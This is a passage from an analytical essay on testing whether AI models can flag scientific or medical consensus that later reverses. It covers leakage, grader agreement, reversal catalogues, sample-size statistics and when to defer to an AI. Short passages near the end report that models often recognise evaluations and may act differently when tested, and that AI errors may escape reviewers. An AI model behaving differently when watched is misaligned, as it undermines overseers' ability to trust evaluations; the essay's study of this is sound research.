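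The study also has no false alarm rate. A question doesn't assert that its premise is wrong, so a premise that survives can't be counted as an error by the method. To turn the study into a test of flags, Mao would need each system to state a probability that the premise is false.

### Memory or foresight?

GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024, so they could include the outcomes of many of these disputes. Mao therefore repeated the comparison with four cutoffs and about 50 questions per method at each cutoff. Mao scored the questions using papers from the four years after each cutoff, except that the last window ended in June 2026. The table gives the number of refuted premises.

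| Method | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts in a fixed template | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts worded by GPT-4.1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Random papers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the 200 questions from direct prompting had refutations, both in the 2010 group. That is the oldest group, so the model has had the most chance to read about its reversals. This fits memory better than foresight, but two cases are very weak evidence. If the two refutations had been distributed at random among the 200 questions, both would have landed in the 2010 group about 6% of the time. The random-paper questions, which involved no language model, also had refutations only in the two older periods, so findings from those years may have been easier to overturn.

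Later papers answered about 15% of the questions produced by direct prompting when the cutoff fell before the end of the model's training, and about 16% when it fell after. The share should have dropped if direct prompting had mostly relied on remembered outcomes. Mao's explanation is that the model has learned which topics are popular, which is enough to write questions that attract attention but not to identify which finding is wrong.

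The result for conflicts worded by GPT-4.1 is more encouraging. With the 2024 cutoff, papers published after the model's training ended overturned 5 of 50 premises, so memory of those papers can't explain the result. The rate was about the same in earlier periods.

Mao concludes that the foresight comes chiefly from conflicts in the old evidence, which the language model puts into words. The results across all four cutoffs support this only partly. The fixed template led to no refutations, and later papers answered about 9% of its questions, compared with 7% for random papers. The conflicts alone therefore achieved little, and most of the improvement came from the wording. GPT-4.1 may have written questions that were easier to grade, or it may have recognised which paper in a pair was weaker. The second would be the kind of judgment a flag needs, but the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

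### Who decides that a premise has fallen?

GPT-4.1 graded these comparisons from abstracts alone, and Mao checked the grading on 90 questions. GPT-4.1 reported relevant follow-up 74% of the time with the right papers and 20% of the time when Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question. Its grades therefore depended on more than a shared topic, but they were too lenient.

Two human raters, a professional annotation team and a non-expert who had worked on the question-writing system, labelled the same 90 questions without knowing which method had written them. Mao measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

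kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mao found a very low kappa, 0.17, among the human raters for both the outcome labels and the premise labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raters gave the same label between 41% and 44% of the time. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, 42% agreement gives a kappa of (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.17.

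GPT-4.1 agreed slightly more with the professional team, at 0.26 on outcomes. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60 but with the team at only 0.21. Checking one model against another is cheap and common, but here it would have made the grading look far more reliable than it was.

The main result can disappear with a different grader. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87 of the 90 premises "still plausible" and none refuted. In a separate sample, conflicts worded by a model led to more refutations than direct prompting with either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 as grader, but with GPT-4 Turbo neither method led to any. Mao accepts that the percentages mean little on their own and defends only comparisons made by the same grader. That is reasonable, but the comparisons still come from one author and one branch of astronomy.

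Mao has also set up a test that no current model can pass from memory. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 new questions, 50 from each of four automatic methods, and published digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone can detect later edits. Papers from 2027 to 2030 will decide the results, so nobody who knew the outcome could have reworded the questions. Scoring can begin in 2031. The test will be informative about refuted premises only if the grading improves. Mao plans to use a simpler set of labels, which human raters must first be able to apply consistently.

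### Medical advice after it has changed

Medicine has many documented changes of advice, but researchers have mostly tested whether models give the new advice. Those tests measure recall and provide only indirect evidence of whether a model would have doubted the old advice before it changed.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane's reviewers had changed their conclusion. Eight models had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three answers would pick the outdated one 33% of the time, so the models were mostly bad at the questions rather than attached to old views. Many of the changes were also from "not enough evidence" to a firm answer, which is not a reversal.

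More relevantly, they also found that older reviews appeared more often than newer ones in the public training data of the model OLMo, since people had had longer to cite and discuss them. Before a reversal, this repetition favours the consensus.

Stronger models do better on current medical advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. It chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, the models tested were only about a quarter to a half as accurate as they were on current guidelines. A tester therefore can't assume that a present-day model knows what experts believed in 1990, and should state the consensus of the time in the prompt.

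Models can also defer too much to old documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated recommendation. Part of this effect comes from instructions to follow the document. Two small models abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers without such an instruction, and 66% and 75% with one. A backtest dossier consists entirely of old documents. If a model adopts what it reads there, leakage will be less of a problem, but the model will repeat the consensus instead of judging it.

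In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models both an old recommendation and the evidence from its revised guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of 1,709 revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9% of them into its advice, often because it omitted a detail. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fully incorporated 58.5% of the revisions but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Models therefore usually accept a change when they are shown it, but this is far easier than noticing beforehand that a change is needed.

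### Predicting which findings will hold up

Replication research comes closer to a test of flags, because it includes both findings that held up and findings that failed. A new experiment is also a more objective check on a finding than a grader's reading of abstracts.

Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, used software to extract claims from published abstracts, such as that one gene activates another. They compared these claims with the results of a large experiment that had forced cells to overproduce one gene's product and measured the effect on other genes. They trained statistical models to predict which claims the experiment would support. The models used facts about the surrounding literature, such as how many separate research groups had studied the same pair of genes, rather than the arguments in the papers.

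Where the experiment showed a clear effect, the models predicted whether a paper had its direction right with an AUC of 0.77 on one set of claims and 0.74 on another. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For predicting whether there was a clear effect at all, the AUCs were only 0.58 and 0.54. Spotting an accepted treatment that does nothing requires this second kind of prediction, so this approach would probably miss many medical reversals.

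Still, the study suggests that a model could look for weak points in a consensus by checking how many independent groups produced the evidence. Claims held up better when several independent communities had studied them, and worse when the supporting papers shared authors, institutions and references. The prestige of the journal or the scientists did not help.

*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt to predict replication in the social and behavioural sciences with three AI systems. The systems roughly matched the spread of human experts' ratings but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times (2026) that AI predictions of this kind were "still not that impressive."

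Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports later, better results from a public competition run by the centre. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. Answering 50% every time earns a Brier score of 0.25. None of the ten teams beat that score in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which covered health behaviour and had only 41 usable claims. These counts use each team's best model, so they overstate how well the teams did.

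The lowest-rated claims are the closest equivalent to flags. In the second round, 67% of the claims in the bottom fifth failed to replicate, compared with 45% of all claims. In the third, the figures were 71% and 54%. A low rating was modestly informative, multiplying the odds of failure by about 2.5 in the second round and 2.1 in the third. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* also reports that the models gave scores that were too high to claims that failed.

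A failed replication of one psychology experiment differs from the reversal of a consensus. Roughly half of these claims failed to replicate. Where reversals are rarer, most of the findings flagged by a test no more accurate than this one would be false alarms.

### Evidence strength inside a model

A model's internal numerical state might indicate that a claim is weakly supported even when its answers don't. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this in 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model was given short medical claims whose evidence had one of four grades, from high to very low. A simple classifier using the model's internal state typically identified the correct grade 47% of the time. When asked for the grade directly, the models were typically right 22% of the time, slightly below the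 25% expected from guessing.

This large gap is weak evidence of hidden judgment, because a classifier that only counted words and letter sequences in the claims did better than the one using the models' internal states (AUC 0.79 against 0.72). Combining the two did not help. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the internal-state classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUC fell to 0.52. The classifier had apparently learned how people word claims of different grades, which varies between grading systems.

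The models may also be less weak than their poor stated grades suggest. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, where the grade depended on an automatic estimate of how well each trial guarded against bias. The models saw only a sentence about the result, and even an expert could hardly have guessed the trial's quality from that.

The study's collection includes 395 medical practices that a randomised trial later overturned. Almost all of them have the grade "high", for the strong evidence they seemed to have before the reversal, so a model that called one weakly supported would lose a mark for what might have been a correct flag. To use the list for the full test, someone would have to collect the papers available before each trial and add similar practices that trials later confirmed.

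## How many reversals are there to test on, and what can they prove?

The number of past cases limits the size of a test. Reversals of a whole field's view probably number in the dozens. Trials have overturned several hundred medical practices, and the same journals contain trials of practices that held up. These are enough to show whether a model can tell weak advice from sound advice at all, and to compare two models that differ a lot. They are too few to detect small differences between models, and most of the cases are minor.

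We can only guess the number of famous reversals, because it depends on what counts as one. A list that included stomach ulcers, tuberculosis, parity and continental drift might reach thirty or fifty. Total reversals are rare in mature fields, according to Scientific American, so a much longer list would probably have to include gradual changes.

### Hundreds of medical practices

Medicine offers more cases because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles that examined a medical practice, most tested a new one, but 363 tested one that was already standard. As HospiMedica reported, 146 (40%) reversed the standard practice by finding it no better than a lesser alternative,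 and 138 (38%) reaffirmed it. The other 79 were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, continued the search in the same journal up to 2017 and added *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 onwards. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, 1,644 of which tested established ones. In 415 trials, the result went against the practice. They dropped 19 that were contradicted by systematic reviews, which assess all the studies on a question, leaving 396 reversals.

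*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* does the same for high-impact cancer journals and finds a much lower rate:

| Catalogue | Period | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal | 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
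| Cancer journals | 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The first two catalogues cover different articles, so together they list 542 reversals, though some practices may appear more than once.

The reaffirmed practices can serve as controls. Somebody doubted each one enough to run a trial, and the trial supported it. They also come from the same journals and years as the reversals, so a model can't separate the two groups by period or style. Prasad's catalogue alone gives 146 reversals and 138 controls. The larger catalogue has 1,229 further trials of established practices, but it combines favourable results with inconclusive ones, so a tester would have to separate them.

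### Forty per cent of what?

Prasad's study found that 40% of the articles testing a standard practice in one journal went against the practice. Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research firm, began its summary of the study by stating that "About 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective", but the study doesn't support this, because researchers don't choose what to test at random. For example, nobody runs a trial that withholds insulin from people with type 1 diabetes, because nobody doubts that they need it. Editors may also prefer surprising results.

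The base rate for all medical practices is therefore unknown. It is probably well below 40%, because so many untested practices are plainly sound, though some may be errors that nobody has thought to look for. The figure also depends heavily on the journals and the period, falling from 40% to 13% across the three catalogues. The denominator matters even within one catalogue, where the 396 reversals are 24% of the trials of established practices, 13% of all the trials and 6% of all the articles.

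If a user asks an AI about a practice that researchers are already testing in a large trial, a base rate of reversal between 13% and 40% is reasonable. That range would be far too high for a practice picked at random from a textbook.

### Entries that need checking

An entry in the catalogue may not reflect a reversed consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that people used it outside research, a definition they acknowledge may be broad. The 20 entries they describe in detail include wearable fitness trackers for weight loss and vitamin A for newborns in poor countries. The World Health Organization had already said there wasn't enough evidence to recommend vitamin A for these newborns, so there was hardly a consensus to reverse.

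Some of the answers are also weak. The trial behind the entry on the sleeping pill zopiclone had 46 participants, of whom 16 took the pill and 12 took a placebo. The entry on mammograms for women in their forties relies on a British trial that found 17% fewer breast cancer deaths among women invited to screening. The confidence interval ran from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the trial didn't establish a benefit, but it is poor evidence that there is none.

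The catalogue's dates need checking too. Its entry on hormone therapy cites an overview from 2013, but the decisive trial reported in 2002. A tester who set the cutoff just before 2013 would give the model the trial's result and eleven years of later evidence. Bypass surgery on a beating heart also appears twice among the 20, once for each of two trials.

A cautious tester could keep only the 209 reversals that a systematic review confirmed. Reviews of another 109 were inconclusive, and 78 had no review. After the tester removes duplicates and practices that few experts had endorsed, I estimate that between 100 and 200 good cases might remain. This assumes that about half or more of the 209 pass these checks, so it would help to count them before planning the test.

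### What ten cases can show

Suppose a model flags seven of ten reversals. Its detection rate in the test is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. At a true rate of 35%, a model would still flag seven or more of ten cases about 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 93% it would flag seven or fewer about as often. More cases narrow the interval slowly:

| Reversals in the test | Flagged | 95% interval for the detection rate |
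|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 30 | 21 | 51% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

Ten reversals can still be informative if the test includes controls. Suppose the model flags seven of the ten reversed views and none of ten accepted views that held up. If it had picked seven of the 20 at random, the chance that all seven would be reversals is about 1 in 650. The tester could be fairly sure that the model was responding to some difference between the two groups, though it might be a clue in the wording or a memory of the outcome.

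Ten controls would leave the false alarm rate very uncertain, because a model with a true rate of 30% would still raise no false alarms about 3% of the time. When a model raises no false alarms in n controls, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 controls even if the model makes no mistakes. In fields where reversals are rare, the usefulness of a flag depends mostly on this rate, so a tester with limited time should collect more controls than reversals.

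Comparing two models takes more cases. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the models really differ by the stated amount. For detection rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of reversals needed for each model is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 30% and 50%, this gives 93 cases per model. Testing both models on the same reversals can reduce the number if they tend to catch the same ones. For example, if the cases that only the weaker model catches make up 5% of the test, about 57 shared cases are enough. But for rates of 45% and 50%, the formula gives about 1,565 cases per model, nearly three times the number of reversals in the two large catalogues. A developer therefore can't use this method to find out whether a new version is slightly better than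 the last one.

### Cases that share a cause

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but many medical reversals aren't. Hormone therapy and beating-heart surgery both looked good in observational studies, which compare patients who happened to get different treatments. A model that always discounts such studies would catch both errors, but the second success would add little evidence about its judgment.

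*Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (Ioannidis, 2005) followed up 45 claims that a treatment worked, all from studies cited more than 1,000 times. Later research contradicted 7 of the claims, found weaker effects for another 7, and replicated 20. The other 11 remained largely unchallenged. A simple rule of doubting claims from studies without random assignment would have flagged only 6 of the 45, including 5 of the 14 that later research contradicted or weakened.

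Someone who flagged only those six claims would have caught 5 of the 14, with one false alarm among the other 31. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 11, close to the imaginary model's 12, and requires no understanding of medicine. The figure is very uncertain because it rests on only six claims, and some of the unchallenged claims may be wrong. But a model could score well on a set like this by applying the rule, then fail on a disputed trial.

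Statisticians allow for shared causes by calculating an effective number of cases. If n cases fall into equal groups of m, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two cases in the same group, then

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 40 reversals fall into four groups of ten, and cases within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 7 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much as 14. A tester can reduce the problem by labelling each case beforehand with the main reason the experts went wrong, such as observational data, small trials or reliance on a laboratory measurement, and reporting a score for each reason. Controls should share those features. For example, the link between smoking and lung cancer could be a control for observational data, because that consensus has held.

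### Ways to get more cases

Minor reversals are the easiest to add. They come with controls, and current models are less likely to remember how an obscure dispute ended. Ioannidis also found no significant difference between famous studies and less-cited matched ones in the share of results that later research refuted, so obscure claims may be refuted about as often as famous ones. The disadvantage is that few people strongly defended the minor practices, so a model that spots a doubtful use of vitamin A hasn't shown that it could reject a theory on which specialists have built their careers.

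Testing each case at several cutoffs adds less evidence than it appears to. Models with yearly cutoffs could make such tests easier for recent decades, but answers about the same case are likely to be similar. If a model with a 1960 cutoff overlooks the problem with Palmer's stain, one with a 1970 cutoff probably will too. If 20 reversals are each tested at three cutoffs, and the correlation between answers about the same case is 0.8, the 60 answers provide about as much evidence as 23 independent ones.

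There are far more single findings than reversals of consensus, and a tester can have some of them checked by new experiments. Roughly half of the claims in the replication competitions failed to replicate, so a few hundred claims would give narrow intervals for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. But a single psychology result usually has one team behind it, whereas a consensus has survived some scrutiny. Success on single findings is therefore good evidence that a model can read a paper critically, but weaker evidence that it can judge a whole literature.

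Reversals from after a model's release are the most valuable cases. They are scarce for famous theories but more common for medical practices. At the rates in the Herrera-Perez catalogue, the three journals together publish about 36 reversals a year, and about three times as many trials that support an established practice or are inconclusive. A tester who waited three years would have enough reversals to distinguish a 30% detection rate from a 50% one.

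A tester could also choose the cases before the results are known, because researchers publicly register most large trials before starting them. The tester could list every registered trial of an established practice, ask the model about each practice, and freeze the answers, much as Mao froze the astronomy questions. The main drawback is that the model would be out of date by the time the last results came in. The results would still show whether the method of questioning works, and the tester could add each new model's answers for the trials still running.

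### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

AI systems settled many open problems in mathematics and computer science this autumn, and some of the results went against what experts believed. These cases have exact dates, and their answers are unusually reliable because a computer can check a proof.

The best case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all be satisfied at once. Trying every combination of true and false for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest cases, meaning at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Researchers derived many other results from the hypothesis, for instance that finding a large group of mutually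 connected points in a network must also take exponential time.

On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, was refuted at the same time. All the results that depended on either hypothesis lost their support, but they count as one case because they shared one mistaken assumption.

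Experts left a record of what they believed. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote about SETH and similar assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He said that "we can't be completely confident that these assumptions are true", but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. Williams said in undated slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, that he believed SETH was false and that this was a minority opinion. He was right about SETH, but his doubt wasn't a warning about ETH, a weaker claim that could have been true even though SETH was false.

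The other blogger, Bill Gasarch, wrote a note about two years before he published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In it, he calls two related conjectures "widely believed". He says one reason is that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, but that this is not mathematical evidence. The note is a weaker record than Fortnow's because Gasarch published it only after the refutation.

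On this evidence, ETH was a tentative consensus. Most experts worked as if it were true but knew that nobody had proved it. A model therefore gets no credit for pointing out the lack of a proof, and the tester has to ask for a probability. The question must also be about the mathematical statement rather than practical difficulty. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore gives no reason yet to doubt that 3-SAT is hard in practice.

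The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in November, is a poor test case because there was no expert consensus for the result to reverse. The conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges always joins any two corners of a flat-faced shape in many dimensions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that some researchers expected it to be true and some false, while "most would not wager on either option". Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, describes a 2010 group project that set out to prove or disprove it. As late as July 2026, Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, were studying what a proof would have to look like.

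The same months supplied possible controls. OpenAI's model proved the unique games conjecture, which Fortnow had listed beside SETH in 2016 as an assumption that might be false. The two make a useful pair because Fortnow described them in the same terms on the same day, yet only SETH turned out to be false. Opinion on unique games was still divided then, however, so a better control is the claim that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Most specialists expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, and Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have proved it.

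Estimating a base rate from these cases would be a mistake. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow objected that people who argued from past surprises that P might equal NP "ignore the vast majority of theorems that went the way we expected". AI has also settled only some of the questions. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received in the run that produced the proof of unique games.

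The questions it could settle are a biased sample for another reason. One fast algorithm refutes a claim that a problem is hard, but proving the claim requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm. A proof of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) would also have proved P ≠ NP, which remains open, so ETH was much easier to refute, if false, than to prove, if true. The share of settled hardness assumptions that turned out false will therefore overstate the share of all hardness assumptions that are false.

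A tester could still ask any available model from before October for the probability that each of ETH, the unique games conjecture and VP ≠ VNP is true. If the model gave ETH a notably lower probability than the other two, it would have succeeded on one reversal, which is compatible with any detection rate above 2.5%.

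## Would success on past reversals justify trusting an AI that disagrees with experts now?

Suppose a future test has enough cases, and a model flags most of the reversals and few of the controls. A patient then asks the same company's latest model about a treatment and gets the answer that the guideline is probably wrong. The good score gives the patient a reason to ask someone to recheck the evidence, but it usually isn't enough to justify following the AI over the experts.

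Philosophers call the case for trust the track-record argument. As Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains it, if an authority reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to be right if you replace your own reasons with its verdict. Applied to past reversals, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model got its score by judging the evidence well.
2. The AI that people consult judges evidence as well as the model that took the test.
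3. The errors experts are making now resemble the errors in the test.
4. The AI is as careful and honest outside the test as in it.

If all four are true, a flag raised today is as informative as a flag in the test.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can be right through leakage or luck, and its explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that models trained on nonsense reasoning steps can still reach right answers. A sensible argument given with a correct flag is therefore only weak evidence that the argument led to the flag.

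Luck matters most when a reversal depended on a new experiment or instrument. A model with a 1955 cutoff could not be faulted for failing to predict the result of Wu's parity experiment. If it predicted the result confidently, it would be either guessing or recalling later text that had leaked into its training data.

Before the test, a tester can sort the reversals by whether the papers published by the cutoff already gave good grounds for doubt. A model with good judgment should do much better on the reversals where they did. If it does equally well on the others, it is probably using leaked knowledge from after the cutoff.

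### The model tested and the model used

Vintage models are far weaker than the AI systems people consult, so a vintage model's success would at most support the method its builders used to train and prompt it. Owain Evans likewise describes the purpose of such tests as finding out how well various techniques turn a raw model into a good forecaster. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, wants the tests to produce lessons that people can understand, for example that arguments from analogy tend to work badly. People can then consider whether a lesson should also hold for a stronger model, which they couldn't do with a 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results.

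Evans suggests that developers could narrow the gap by training one model on text up to 2021 and then splitting it into two branches, one that makes more passes over the old text and one that adds newer text. Because the branches would share most of their training, the score of the branch without newer text would be much better evidence about the other. But Finnveden points out that developers must commit to training in date order before an expensive run begins, and it was unclear in 2024 whether doing so would weaken the model.

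Another option is to test vintage models of several sizes and extrapolate. The case for this is that some measures of a model improve predictably with size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = ε + ζ/pᵃ + η/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training text, and researchers fit the other letters to the data. Test scores can be predictable too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the highest score attainable with a given amount of training computation. Limits fitted to earlier models held closely for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematics kept rising.

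The case against such trust is stronger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks on which scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They also note that two models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data. A vintage model learns from different data than a current model because its training text stops at an earlier date.

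A trend can also be hard to detect in small models. Lourie and colleagues could not estimate the trend in loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, and their estimate became accurate only with 256. A team that trains only one model per size might therefore miss a real trend. A rising score across vintage models would be fair evidence about a somewhat larger vintage model, but poor evidence about a frontier model trained on perhaps 200 times as much text.

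### Errors that nobody has found

Every reversal in a test is an error that people eventually recognised. If nobody can judge how well an AI does a task, nobody can directly measure whether its skill at easier tasks carries over. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, discusses this general problem in the context of using AI to do safety research.

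One example is the aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists gave it up because hypotheses in physics are fairly easy to test. Fields such as psychology correct errors less reliably, so they may contain many errors but supply few test cases. A good record on drug trials would be weak support for trusting an AI when it rejects a theory about how childhood shapes personality.

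Undiscovered errors also distort the score. In the earlier example, 980 of 1,000 claims held up. Suppose 20 of those 980 are false but nobody has noticed. A model that flagged only those 20 and the 20 known reversals would make no mistakes, but the tester would record a false alarm rate of 2%. Developers who choose models by score would tend to favour the ones whose objections people have already accepted.

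An AI much more capable than people might also object for reasons no expert can follow, such as a pattern spread across a vast amount of data. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which reviewers may miss because they don't resemble human errors. An expert who can't follow an objection can't tell whether it is a discovery or an alien mistake. Past reversals are little help here, because people could eventually follow the winning argument in each one.

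Indirect tests are possible. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes varying how well people can check a model's training tasks and measuring how this changes its performance on harder-to-check tasks. A tester could adapt this by developing a prompt on reversals that a single trial settled, then trying it on disputes that took decades to resolve. If accuracy hardly fell, that would be modest evidence that the skill extends to errors nobody has found. Redwood Research also suggests testing models on unpublished research. A large trial that has finished but not yet reported results would suit this, because somebody knows the answer and it isn't in any model's training data.

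### A record made for the test

Current AI models seem to rarely depart from accepted ideas or reject them. Evans (2026; University of Chicago, not Owain Evans) reached this conclusion in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* after asking scientists to judge hypotheses that AI systems had derived from the scientists' own papers.

A developer who wants a model to flag expert errors reliably may train it on past reversals, the obvious material. Many of these are usually retold with the same plot, in which a complacent profession ignores an outsider and nobody runs a simple experiment. A model trained on these stories may learn to side with anyone who sounds like Barry Marshall in 1984. In 1987, Peter Duesberg sounded much like Marshall when he wrongly argued that HIV does not cause AIDS.

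Holding back some reversals for the final test will not expose this habit if they follow the same pattern as the training cases. Controls with a credible challenger would expose it. Redwood Research also recommends checking for overfitting with a second, substantially different set of tests. For instance, a model trained on medical reversals could be tested on disputes in geology or mathematics.

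A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. But recognising a test need not change a model's behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding that the awareness models express has only a limited effect.

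*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) proposes holding out training data from after 2020 and checking whether AI agents discover the key results of the following years. Success would be a reason to defer to the agents on research that people can't evaluate. A commenter objected that the agents could tell original research from work that people know how to grade, unless developers restricted the agents' knowledge so severely that they might become much less capable. A vintage model partly avoids this problem. One trained only on text up to 1980, for example, would treat a question about that year as a question about the present.

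### How far a flag should move a reader

Lange proposes treating an AI's verdict as one reason among several, rather than as a replacement for a person's own reasons. A user should not defer to the AI if the question lies outside the area where it has been validated, if it makes systematic errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence the AI probably didn't consider. When an AI contradicts the experts, they will usually count as such an authority. The user then has to weigh the AI's flag as evidence, and the likelihood ratio from the test determines how much weight to give it.

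No published test has measured this ratio for flags against a consensus, so the following figures are invented. A model flags 24 of 40 reversals (60%) and 8 of 40 controls (20%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. One reader thinks a textbook claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. Another gives a 20% chance to a practice that researchers already doubt enough to test in a large trial. A flag multiplies each reader's odds by 3:

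- 1 to 49 becomes 3 to 49, a probability of 3/52, or about 6%.
- 1 to 4 becomes 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 5.9. The readers should also allow for the chance that the record does not apply to the model or question at hand. Suppose they put that chance at 50%, and assume that if the record does not apply, the AI flags 40% of claims whether or not they are sound. The chance of a flag is then 50% for a false claim (the average of 60% and 40%) and 30% for a sound one (the average of 20% and 40%), so the ratio falls to about 1.7.

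| Chance of error before the flag | After the flag, ratio of 3 | Range for ratios of 1.5 to 5.9 | If the record has an even chance of applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3% to 11% | 3% |
| 20% | 43% | 28% to 59% | 29% |

Neither reader should conclude that the experts are probably wrong. For the reader who starts at 2%, that would take a ratio above 49.

The two readers also still disagree widely. Bringing them together would take what Planned Obsolescence calls "giant likelihood ratios". A trial with a ratio of 1,000 would bring them to 95% and 99.6%. A flag can't bring them that close, but it can help someone decide which trial to run.

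A second AI that raises the same flag adds less evidence than the first because models tend to go wrong on the same questions, as on BrainBench. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each AI would raise a 20% probability to 69%, which is too high.

### The case for modest use

A ratio of 3 can still help someone decide which claims to re-examine. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the imaginary model flags 12 of them along with 196 sound ones. A team that reviewed all 208 flagged claims would examine 12 of the errors, while a team that picked 208 at random would examine about 4. At this stage, the team would lose only reading time to the false alarms.

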